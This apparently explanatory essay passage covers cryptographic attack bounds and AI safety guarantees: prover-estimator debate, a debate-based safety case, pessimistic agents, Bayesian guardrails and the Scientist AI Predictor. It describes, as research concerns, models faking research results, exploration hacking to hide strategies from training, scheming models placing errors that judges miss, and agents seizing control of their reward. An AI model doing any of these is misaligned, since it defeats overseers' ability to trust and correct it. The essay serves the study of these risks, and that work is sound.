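Others have used the refutation to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers instead of quantum ones. CIRG calls these attacks slightly subexponential and separate from Anthropic's. One example is *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It treats a simplified version of structured LWE, with n secret numbers that are all 0 or 1 and errors from a short range, and it assumes the theorem behind the ETH refutation. If n = 256, the errors have three possible values and the hidden constant is 1, the paper's formula gives about 2^324 steps, more than the 2^256 needed to try every secret. The paper describes the sizes at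 which its method would start to help as "astronomical" and does not claim a practical attack.

A similar result applies to elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic. According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to find private keys on b-bit curves in expected time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))). Older general methods take about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2^128 for the common curve P-256. If the hidden constant is 1, the new method takes 2^152 steps for P-256 and becomes faster than the older ones only beyond 65,536 bits. The Bochum paper gives no concrete running time for P-256.

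### How much weight a trend deserves

The estimate of more than 2^1000 operations applies to the lattice attack as of November 2026. It isn't a lower limit on what future attacks will need, and CIRG expects improvements in the near future. Faster hardware alone won't help much, since a millionfold speedup is equivalent to lowering the exponent by only about 20. Bringing the attack on ML-KEM-512 down to 2^128 operations would require dividing the exponent by about eight or more. That would be a big improvement, but it would be unwise to rule it out, because lattice algorithms already had a record of performing better than their guarantees in 1998, when Nguyen and Stern attacked the Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem.

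The effect of a better attack depends on which parameter the improvement applies to, as well as on its size. An attack that handled larger ranks efficiently at degree n = 256 would threaten every version of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even if it were no better than today's attack for large n. A further speed-up that appeared only at enormous degrees might affect neither. Someone who reads that "lattice cryptography has a quasi-polynomial attack" needs to know which parameter grows, and whether anyone plans to increase it, to tell these cases apart.

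The strength of the trend also matters. Raising the degree from 256 to 65,536 gives only 4 times as many bits of security against the module-lattice attack, rather than 256 times. The 3-SAT algorithm barely changes the exponent over the same range. Both results overturned a belief about what is possible, but the lattice result gives designers a much better reason to avoid relying on larger n.

A trend also matters more the longer a system has to stay secure. In guidance that Valsorda quotes, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If someone records a message protected by ML-KEM today, nobody can re-encrypt that copy with a larger key, so an attack that becomes practical in twenty years could still expose it. The risk is lower for signatures, because software makers can usually move to a new scheme before forgery becomes feasible.

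## What do the guarantees for training AI by debate promise?

UK AISI began its search for asymptotic guarantees with *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge and the winner is rewarded. Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, proposed it with two colleagues in 2018. Researchers hope that honesty is the winning strategy, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

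*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a software library. The dispute narrows to which version of the library the company runs, which the judge can check quickly without reading the rest of the code.

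If every claim splits into q subclaims and the splitting continues for d rounds, the full argument ends in q^d claims, called leaves. A debate visits only one leaf, which saves a lot of human effort, but this works only if the debater who is right knows which branch to follow. The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always work out which branch that is.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

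Real debaters often don't know where an argument goes wrong. Beth Barnes's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, described these debates on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. The honest debater would say that the argument looked wrong somewhere, and the dishonest debater would answer that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out. The researchers had quickly found and fixed other problems, but they got stuck on this one, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

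The difficulty of factoring gives an example. Suppose that N is the product of two large secret primes and a dishonest debater claims that N is prime. Both debaters can quickly tell that the claim is false by running a standard test. But the dishonest debater can divide the numbers below N into q intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor of N. To refute this, the honest debater has to say which interval contains a factor, then which part of that interval, and so on until they have factored N, which would also break RSA.

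### The safety case

In 2024, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* announced a programme to sketch safety cases for future AI systems, but said it was unclear whether asymptotic or formal proofs could scale to the most advanced models. A year later, the institute's new alignment team chose to pursue asymptotic guarantees despite this uncertainty, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* worked out what relying on them would require.

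The sketch imagines an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. A copy of the model works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and hands back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To rule this out, the company would have to defend four claims:

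1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a limit ε.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The sketch does not claim that anyone can defend all four today, and it states that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The link from good play to correct answers has the most mathematical support, but for this the sketch relied on a new debate protocol that was still unpublished at the time.

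### How prover-estimator debate works

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the two AI systems have different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely he thinks each claim is. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument into q subclaims.
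3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim. After d rounds, a human judges a claim that is small enough to check directly.

Each round's score depends on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the outcome implied by his new probabilities for its subclaims. Alice gains the difference if she said correctly whether his earlier probability was too high or too low, and loses it if she didn't. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities. The stakes grow each round, so if Bob lies early and has to correct himself later, he loses more than he gained.

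This removes the liar's advantage in the factoring example. Bob no longer has to find the bad interval, because he can give each of the q intervals a probability of about 1/q of containing a factor. Alice gains almost nothing, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. The interval she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's probability for it is off by only 1/q. If she tries the same trick again one level down, he is off by about 1/q².

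The same freedom lets Bob cast doubt on good arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all six of her subclaims, and all six are true. Bob can assign each of them a 10% chance of being false. Each number is close to the truth, but together they allow up to a 60% chance that the conclusion fails. If the conclusion fails only if at least three subclaims are false, the same doubts allow at most a 20% chance of failure.

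Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the difference between these cases with a number ρ, which they call *stability*. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most some small amount, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ times that amount, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument. The argument that needs all six subclaims has ρ = 6, and the one that tolerates two failures has ρ = 2.

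One false step usually ruins a mathematical proof. Scientific conclusions that rest on many noisy studies may be less fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof checker Lean and debate only the rest. They also describe a way to make arguments more stable by voting across many independent pieces of evidence. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and the method's safety depends on that independence.

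### The theorem

The July 2026 version of the paper proves that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if three conditions hold. First, she must have a strategy available that answers the question and every subclaim correctly on all but at most a fraction ε of the questions. Second, her arguments must have stability ρ, again with at most a fraction ε of exceptions. Third, training must have reached an approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Bob's play is nearly the best response to Alice's, and Alice couldn't do noticeably better with any other strategy, given that Bob would respond to it.

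The proof compares Alice's reward when she is honest with her reward when she isn't. By being honest, she can guarantee herself about 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate, whatever Bob does. If she answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, a good enough Bob can limit her to (1−γ)/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η. The theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and requires each player's reward to be within η of the best they could get. If γ were 5ε or more, Alice could gain more than this by switching to honesty, so the players wouldn't be in equilibrium. Of the five ε's, two come from the questions on which the other conditions fail, one from the error η in Bob's limit on Alice, and two from imperfect play.

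Bob's strategy must also take a feasible amount of computation, since a theorem that needed an all-powerful Bob would bring back the problem with the original debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the strategy step by step. Bob starts by treating all 2^q combinations of answers to Alice's subclaims as equally likely. If some test based on Alice's strategy can tell his probabilities from the truth by more than a small margin, he shifts them slightly in the direction that the test indicates. A standard result about this kind of correction shows that he needs only a limited number of them. After that, Alice can't exploit his errors by more than the margin.

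Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction uses the true answers. But it proves that a Bob of limited size exists. For questions of length n, his size is

O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²),

where each step may consult Alice's model once. The factor 2^(3q) comes from keeping track of every combination of answers. The factor d²/η² comes from splitting the allowance η across the rounds, which forces the margin in each round to be smaller. Bob plays in about d rounds, so a whole debate costs O(q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η²) queries to Alice's model.

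### The theorem with numbers in it

Suppose that each claim has six subclaims, the argument is eight levels deep, its stability is 2 and ε is 0.01. The theorem then promises correct answers to more than 95% of the questions. With the hidden constant set to 1, the cost of one debate comes from these factors:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| q | 6 |
| 2^(3q) | 262,144 |
| d³ | 512 |
| 1/η², with η = 0.01/2^9 | about 2.6×10^9 |
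| Total, multiplied by n | about 2×10^18·n queries |

The full argument has 6^8 leaves, or about 1.7 million. So the bound on the number of queries to a neural network in one debate is more than a trillion times that, even before multiplying by n. For a question of 10,000 bits, about a page of text, the bound is 2×10^22 queries.

One figure counts queries to an AI model, and the other counts leaves of the full argument, each of which needs a human judgement. Human judgements are much scarcer, and a debate needs only one. The protocol also makes that judgement more informative. In an ordinary debate, Bob would hit a single hidden flaw about once in 1.7 million debates if he chose branches at random. With the protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of debates needed for a useful training signal on the order of ρ^d, which is 256 here.

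The figure of 2×10^18·n is also an upper bound on what suffices, not an estimate of what a debate would need. It applies to the Bob in the proof, who keeps a table of all the combinations. A trained network might reach equally good probabilities with far less work. Nobody has shown that it can't, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list finding a lower limit on Bob's size as an open problem. Like the loose reductions in cryptography, the theorem's bound therefore gives no useful assurance that debate is feasible at this size, but it isn't evidence that debate is infeasible.

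Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim a saving at such sizes. They claim an asymptotic one, and only for very stable arguments, in which ρ is much smaller than q. Putting larger depths into the same formulas shows how far away it is for the example:

| Depth d | Leaves in the full argument (6^d) | Bound on queries per debate, ignoring n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7×10^6 | 2×10^18 |
| 50 | 8×10^38 | 1×10^46 |
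| 96 | 5×10^74 | 3×10^74 |

The bound falls below the number of leaves only when the depth reaches 96, and nobody could write down an argument that large. By that measure, the Bob in the proof is a galactic algorithm. If ρ equals q, as it does when a conclusion needs all its subclaims, the bound grows faster than the full argument and never falls below it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* in June 2025, a month after the safety case. The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects and notes in a footnote.

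An earlier statement of the theorem also shows how large a "constant" can be. If checking the full argument took about n^c steps, each claim had to have q subclaims, where q was about c·(8/ε)^c. This q is harmless by the asymptotic standard because it doesn't depend on n, but it is 1.28 million when c = 2 and ε = 0.01. Bob's size was proportional to 2^(2q), which for that q has about 770,000 digits. In the corrected theorem, q is a separate quantity that can be as small as six.

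### Will training find the equilibrium?

The theorem applies to players who are already close to their best play. It doesn't guarantee that training will get them there, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* finds the biggest gaps in its argument at this step. Its only evidence that training could reach the equilibrium in reasonable time is that an algorithm can quickly solve games of this type when they are small enough to write out as a table, and debate between neural networks is too large for that.

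The sketch also warns that debate may have "bad constants or exponents". Some of a model's knowledge may be intuitive, like an experienced researcher's sense of which projects are promising. Turning that knowledge into an explicit argument might take an enormous tree of claims, and the bound on the resources needed grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

Training may also have difficulty telling an honest Alice from one who is sometimes wrong. In the example, an honest Alice earns 1/512 per debate on average, or about 0.002, and an Alice who is wrong 5% of the time can earn only about 0.0001 less. The last round alone can add or subtract up to 1, so training has to detect that small difference among much larger swings from one debate to the next.

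A model might also avoid the equilibrium on purpose. In *exploration hacking*, a model never tries certain strategies, such as a strong counterargument it would rather hide from humans, so training never rewards them. The score then levels off, and training looks finished. The safety case therefore requires *exploration guarantees*, evidence that the model isn't missing out on much reward. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly drops, she probably had no weakness that Bob had been choosing not to exploit. But according to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

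The first full experiment with the protocol failed to produce truthful reasoning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, as Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob debated multiple-choice questions about long passages of text, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. In line with the theory, Guan and Hou updated Bob more often than Alice: Bob at every training step and Alice at every fifth. To help Bob further, they trained him directly on the true answers to the subclaims. The models still either settled on strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or stopped exchanging useful information.

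Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't automatically produce good behaviour under ordinary training methods, and argue that the experiment's small scale isn't the only reason. The experiment can't really settle whether scale is the only reason, because Alice received at most 20 updates in at most 100 training steps. The theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, which is a lot to expect from a one-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed even to output a valid probability. The result is good evidence that the equilibrium isn't easy to reach, but we can infer little from it about what a much stronger model would do.

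Earlier experiments with simpler forms of debate leave a similar gap. According to the safety case, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not reliably when everyone had the same information. Most of these debates were shallow. Irving has written that later experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. In his 2026 interview he said that models arguing back and forth lost accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. By that standard, the example's eight levels would make a long debate.

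### What the human judge contributes

Even perfect play in a debate leads only to whatever answer the judges would support. The safety case compares debate with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess the end of each line of argument. That process would take too much work to run, and debate is supposed to produce the same answers with far less. Matching those answers helps only if the imaginary process mostly gives true ones.

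It could fail in several ways. A debater could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each one looks true by itself but the whole argument is invalid. Some other debate protocols punish this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. The judges may also share a bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but training teaches the model to exploit consistent ones. Humans are also too slow to judge every debate, so the sketch has another AI imitate their judgements, which adds a further source of error.

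UK AISI has suggested a weaker assumption, that judges are wrong on a small, unknown fraction of the claims they see. The goal would be a protocol that detects when those errors could reverse the final answer, and then reports uncertainty instead of an answer.

### How much damage a small error rate allows

Even if everything so far works and the model is wrong at most 5% of the time, its safety depends on how much damage a wrong answer can do. The safety case covers only *low-stakes* settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage and the company keeps training the model while using it.

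For such settings the sketch uses a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the model does in total than an aligned one would have done. If the training signal is perfect and the company retrains after every k decisions, the total loss over T decisions is at most on the order of

(largest loss from one decision) × k × √T.

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. This asymptotic guarantee is attractive because the system gets safer per decision the longer it runs.

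But debate doesn't provide a perfect training signal. To account for this, a footnote in the safety case adds a second term, equal to the largest loss from one decision times the error rate times T. Suppose the company retrains after every 10 decisions, the error rate is 5% and the hidden constant is 1. After a million decisions, the first term is 10,000 times the largest loss and the second is 50,000 times. After 100 million decisions, the figures are 100,000 and 5 million. The bound on the average loss therefore levels off at 5% of the largest possible loss instead of shrinking to zero, however long the system runs.

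The safety case then depends on how many bad actions the model would need for successful sabotage. If one run in the datacentre involves 1,000 actions, an error rate of 5% allows about 50 bad ones. The company would have to show that sabotage takes clearly more than 50, and that the model can't spread it over several runs. Resetting the datacentre makes spreading it harder, but copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do.

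### Errors that a model can place

An error rate is an average over all questions, so it doesn't limit how often the model is wrong on any particular kind of question. If 1% of the questions are about whether a piece of code is safe to run, the model could get all of these wrong and still be right 99% of the time, which would satisfy the theorem's guarantee of more than 95%.

This would hardly matter if errors fell at random, because a model that is wrong on 5% of all questions would be wrong on about 5% of the important ones. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they fall. A smaller ε helps only up to a point, because even at an error rate of one in a million, a model that answers a billion questions could choose a thousand to get wrong.

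Repeated checking has the same weakness. In the safety case, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished research paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a one-in-twenty chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, its chance of passing three would be one in 8,000. But a deceptive model will look for a falsehood that the judges reliably miss, and a paper containing it may pass three debates as easily as one.

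For this reason, the safety case assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. This assumption is workable only because the harm that the model can do in its offline datacentre is already limited. For settings in which a single action could be catastrophic, the sketch offers some possible reasons for optimism but no argument. For example, people plausibly make fewer mistakes in judging severe errors, so the errors they miss would be mostly harmless. That may well be true when the model's errors are unintentional, but a scheming model would look for severe errors that people miss.

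### What Irving expects from theory

In 2026 Irving left government to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million, much of it for AI systems that automate the research. Debate is one of several lines of work it hopes to combine.

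Resolution's founders say they don't aim to prove asymptotic guarantees for neural networks. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for any that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence. The founders plan to prove theorems that rest on assumptions about the training process, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. They expect the theorems to give them some confidence "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold". They also write that debate would be useless if its equilibria were safe but practical training couldn't reach them, and they list whether training can reach them among the problems they want to work on.

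Irving told 80,000 Hours that none of the current methods for supervising models stronger than their supervisors definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a toy setting. He also said that obfuscated arguments still lack a good solution, although he co-wrote the paper on prover-estimator debate.

He does expect theory to provide a way to choose between training methods before anyone has a superintelligent model to test them on. A theorist might describe an obstacle precisely, then prove in a simplified model that one algorithm overcomes it and another doesn't. AI companies could try the better algorithm at full scale, without treating the proof as a guarantee about their own systems. A proof that every known method fails would be just as valuable to him, because it would be a reason to slow down.

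The prover-estimator theorem is already useful in this way. It shows a flaw in ordinary debate, why asking for probabilities helps, and that arguments must be stable for the method to work. Experimenters can test whether real arguments are stable, a question UK AISI has listed among its open problems. These uses don't depend on the figure of 2×10^18·n queries. To cite the theorem in a safety case for a particular model, a developer would need a far smaller figure and evidence that training had reached the equilibrium.

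## Does a bound that holds at every training step solve the problem?

The debate theorem applies to a model only after training has brought it close to its best play, and nobody can say when that happens. Another group of researchers has tried to find guarantees that hold from the beginning instead. They first studied idealised agents that need far more computation than anyone has. In 2026 this work led to a theorem about every step in the training of an AI system.

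### Guarantees that start at an unknown date

A system that maximises a reward might learn to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that should have no reason to do so. The agent is sealed in a room with a human operator and tries to maximise only the reward it receives before the door opens, so anything it arranges outside the room comes too late to affect that reward.

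But the agent has to learn this from experience, and it acts on the model of the world it currently finds most probable. In one possible model, the reward is the number the computer's memory eventually contains, which someone outside could change later. An agent that believed this would have a reason to manipulate the outside world, and the model fits the data perfectly as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a lower starting probability to models that need more working memory while the door is shut. They assume that an accurate model needs extra memory to keep track of the outside world during that time.

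They prove that after some episode the agent uses only harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty on memory gets harsher. The theorem doesn't specify which episode this is or how harsh the penalty must be, and it doesn't limit what the agent does before then.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that some agents may not survive long enough to benefit from an asymptotic guarantee. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward approaches the best it could still achieve in any computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one such agent, Inq.

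Suppose an agent of this kind gives up on a risky action after 100 attempts. It also has to do well in an environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far but pays the maximum reward forever after attempt 101. An agent that never makes that attempt fails there, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, it survives 100 attempts with probability 37% and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.004%. Under the theorem's assumption that the real environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever, the agent is certain to end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

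A destroyed agent still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it only with the best it could do from its current position. Some questions can't be tested safely, so the three researchers propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and in the long run performs at least as well as the mentor. That guarantee also sets no date by which the agent must reach the mentor's level.

### Guarantees for a whole lifetime

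*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a guarantee that covers an agent's entire lifetime. The agent considers enough world models to cover, for example, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent asks the mentor to act. For any event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a probability of at least 1−δ of never being the first to cause it, even if its designers can't describe the event. However, Cohen and Hutter write that nobody can run the calculation this agent requires.

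*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to an agent that imitates a human. In a toy test, the imitator had about half a million candidate models of a travel agent with demanding clients. It asked the travel agent for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used the same way of selecting models to build a guardrail that blocks risky actions. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. An action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks so. A guardrail that consulted every conceivable theory would block almost every action, so it has to drop the implausible theories without dropping the correct one.

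Their first result assumes that the observations are independent samples from a fixed source. After some number N of them, the true risk is never higher than the risk under a theory that is both cautious and plausible. The result doesn't specify N. Their second result allows any kind of data and holds at every step:

1. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and new observations change it into a posterior weight.
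2. If the data really come from the true theory, one divided by its weight never rises on average. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as nobody can expect to profit from a share whose price never rises on average.
3. So with probability at least 1−δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.
4. The guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all theories that are at least as probable. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory always stays in.
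5. The highest risk under any remaining theory is then at least as high as the true risk.

They tested the rule in a game with ten levers. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average payout of each lever, and too large a payout causes an explosion that ends the game. Each of the 1,024 possible strings has the same prior weight, 1/1,024. For 95% confidence, α must be below about 0.00005. This guarantee is concrete because all the numbers that go into it are known.

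In 10,000 simulated games per setting, the guardrail refused nearly every move when α was very small, so it had few explosions but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely refused a move and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a simple guardrail that averages over all the theories and has no such guarantee. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of moves with a 50% chance of an explosion. A limit on the risk of each move can also still allow a high risk over a whole game, since a 10% risk on each of 25 moves adds up to a 93% risk of an explosion.

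Outside the game, nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory. A common prior in this field halves a theory's weight for every bit in the shortest program that describes it. If the true theory needed a program of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, α would have to be below 2^-1000. The guardrail would then keep nearly every theory that the data hadn't ruled out, and a single theory that overestimates harm could block an action.

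Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among six open problems. Another is that a neural network would have to estimate all these probabilities, and its errors could be dangerous.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the problem of a network that is itself dangerous. They call their proposed system Scientist AI. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several of his co-authors work at LawZero, a research organisation in Montréal.

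Its central part is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior and updating on every record in a fixed dataset. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so the Predictor approximates them.

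Before training, software labels each record either as an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something that somebody said. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would be accurately recorded as something the society said. The Predictor therefore has to explain why people say things instead of learning to say them. Developers also never use the effects of its answers to train it or to choose between versions of it, so training never rewards it for causing anything, even though it can predict what its answers would cause.

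The designers describe a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the event is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the log-odds of the event by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and for a small risk an increase of 0.1 means about 10% more risk.

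This guardrail relies on the Predictor it is supposed to check, so it will let harmful answers through if the Predictor underestimates their harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the event by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. They measure this risk under the ideal posterior, so hazards with no evidence in the dataset don't count.

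### The limit result and the theorem

An appendix shows that if the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior as training continues, and the posterior's risk is at most A_safe, then the Predictor's risk approaches a value of at most A_safe. It assumes both conditions. The second needs a separate check, because even an ideal Predictor could give many individually acceptable answers that add up to a large risk.

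The convergence assumption doesn't include a rate. It requires only that the share of questions on which the Predictor is off by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero, so a developer can't use it to work out how much training is enough. Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions.

Their main theorem deals with the time before convergence, when training might pass through a dangerous Predictor. It sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. Two quantities then matter:

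- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

At every training step, the probability that the current Predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell and never exceeds C_bad times its initial value, so it is always at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that product either. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, because the paper has none for a real system.

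The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, which alone guarantees very little. Suppose one in a billion Predictors in every band is dangerous before training. A C_bad of one billion then satisfies the requirement even if training makes every Predictor dangerous, but the resulting bound is 100%.

A guarantee is *non-asymptotic* if it holds at every finite size or step. It is concrete only if someone can also put numbers into it. The Scientist AI theorem is non-asymptotic and has no O-notation, but it gives no figure, so it isn't concrete so far. Rousseau's factoring theorem had the same weakness because its constants were unspecified. The debate theorem uses O-notation, but it gave a figure once we set the hidden constant to 1.

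Another weakness is that the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor separately for each step, whereas the guarantee for the lever game covers all steps at once. With a limit of one in a billion per step, the chance that at least one Predictor in a million steps is dangerous could be as high as one in a thousand. This matters mainly if people rely on earlier versions of the Predictor as well as the last one.

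### Which quantities have numbers?

Bengio and colleagues state that neither R_shell nor C_bad is "directly computable in practice". The main quantities in the two results stand as follows:

| Quantity | Figure so far | How a developer could get one |
|---|---|---|
| A_safe, the acceptable increase in log-odds | None | By choosing it |
| R_shell, the dangerous share before training | Only an illustration | Searches can refute a claimed value but can't confirm it |
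| C_bad, the effect of training on that share | None | No direct method, though some tests could give warning signs |
| Risk under the ideal posterior | None, but assumed to be at most A_safe | By checking each intended use |
| Distance from the posterior after a given amount of training | None, but assumed to shrink to zero | No method yet |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the other errors, only a 10^-20000 fraction of Predictors would make all of them.

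Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But almost all of the rarity in the example comes from assuming independence. If a single flaw, such as a tendency to see flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors and occurred in 1% of Predictors, the fraction would be 10^-2.

A second appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with about as many dimensions as there are possible questions. In the simplest version, every direction is equally likely, and a Predictor is dangerous only if a large enough share of its squared error falls on the critical judgements. Suppose 10,000 of a billion dimensions are critical. If a dangerous Predictor must have at least 1% of its squared error there, the formula limits the dangerous fraction to about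 10^-12,800,000. If the threshold is 0.001%, the average share for a random direction, the limit is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The paper doesn't specify the share for any real harm. It also notes that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

The case for a small C_bad is that training never receives a signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. They could still become more common by accident if they share features that training favours. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of this effect to be roughly proportional to the number of critical judgements. For the chatbot, with a proportionality constant of 1, training could make dangerous Predictors e^10,000 (about 10^4,343) times as common. That would be harmless if their initial share were 10^-20,000, but at 10^-4,000 the bound would be vacuous.

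They also suggest experiments. Testers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Testers could also check whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, help to identify dangerous Predictors within a band. If they did, C_bad might be large. The paper reports no such experiments and lists bounds on R_shell for specific threats as future work. Researchers have computed bounds on the error rates of some real networks, but those bounds don't measure the share of dangerous networks in a loss band.

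### Scope and objections

The theorem covers only harm from hidden goals or similar coordinated errors in the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, and data selected to steer the result. They also exclude agents built around the Predictor and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The software that labels the data has not been built, and only its requirements are listed.

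One of the objections they address is that a system trained to predict the world might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that training uses a fixed dataset, so influencing later events can't improve the Predictor's score. Developers may record those events for a future training run, but they don't use them to reward the current Predictor. This is a good answer to the worry that training would directly reward manipulation.

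A bound that holds at every training step doesn't rule out a network that develops goals of its own by accident. The paper argues that such a network would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare before training and which nothing in training favours. That argument is only as strong as the case that R_shell and C_bad are small. A coordinated pattern can also have a simple cause, since one bad habit can affect thousands of answers. So that training penalises such habits, the paper requires safety questions to make up at least a minimum share of training. The size of the penalty depends on that share, which the paper doesn't specify.

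Another objection is that the network might contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. Scientist AI includes a component that proposes explanations in plain language, and the Predictor has to assign a probability to each statement in them. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

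Critics might also say that a system without goals can't compete with agents that plan and act. The reply is that developers can put the planning into separate code that people can inspect, and use the Predictor as its guardrail. The theorem doesn't cover whether this combination is safe.

The paper suggests that readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can use the limit result instead, which doesn't need it. A developer who did so would still have to show that the ideal posterior is safe enough, and would again not know when in training the guarantee starts to hold.

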